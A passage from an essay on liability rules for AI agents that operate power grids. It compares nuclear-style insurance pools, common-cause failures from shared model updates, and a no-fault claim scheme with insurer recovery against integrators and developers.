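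A pool like the one under Price-Anderson could help small utilities. Suppose 200 utilities that use AI agents each have to buy $50 million of insurance and contribute up to $5 million a year towards losses above that. If one of them, the $5 million cooperative from the earlier example, causes its $500 million blackout, its insurer pays $50 million and the 200 utilities pay $2.25 million each, so the victims are fully compensated. A real pool would have to scale the contributions to each company's size, since $2.25 million is nearly half of what this cooperative is worth.

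Such a pool is vulnerable to common-cause failure. If one faulty update caused ten such blackouts in the same week, the harm would be $5 billion. Insurance would pay $500 million and the pool $1 billion, leaving $3.5 billion unpaid, and some contributors to the pool would face claims of their own. Reactors of the same design can also share a fault, but they don't all receive new software on the same day. The developer's model links the ten accidents, which is a good reason to make the developer contribute to the pool.

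Shielding an AI developer from all liability is also harder to justify than shielding a reactor supplier. Regulators examine a reactor's design before anyone runs it, and the plant operator can inspect the equipment, but a utility can do little to inspect an AI model. Weil told Politico that people broadly understand what prevents nuclear disasters but have no comparable consensus about AI, so the government should not cover the largest AI risks without strong regulation. A developer that faces no liability may also skip an improvement that costs less than the harm it would prevent, as the earlier comparison of prevention costs showed.

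A better rule for the grid would combine a nuclear-style payer with the recovery rights of the UK's insurance rule. On the night the hospital lost its supply, it would work like this:

1. The patients claim from the grid company's insurer, which pays without proof of fault.
2. The insurer examines the logs and recovers part of the money from the integrator if the agent should have checked the current on the second cable.
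3. It recovers money from the developer only if the model was defective or the developer hid a known fault.
4. The grid company bears the share caused by its stale records, through the part of each claim that its policy leaves to it and through higher premiums.

The insurer would have the money and expertise to pursue a claim against a developer, which an injured patient usually lacks. India's experience suggests that developers might respond by refusing to sell models for use in control rooms. A cap on what insurers can recover from developers, except for deliberate or reckless conduct, would reduce that risk but weaken the incentive somewhat.

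Lawmakers would also have to decide which outages the rule covers. A release of radiation from a reactor is easy to identify, but a blackout can involve an AI agent, an operator, a stale record and a late generator. If the company had to pay without proof of fault only when AI was involved, it might keep a human operator who made more mistakes than an AI agent, because her mistakes would cost it less. A rule that covered every wrongful disconnection of a hospital, whether a person or an agent opened the breaker, would avoid that problem, and patients would not have to argue about which of them did it.
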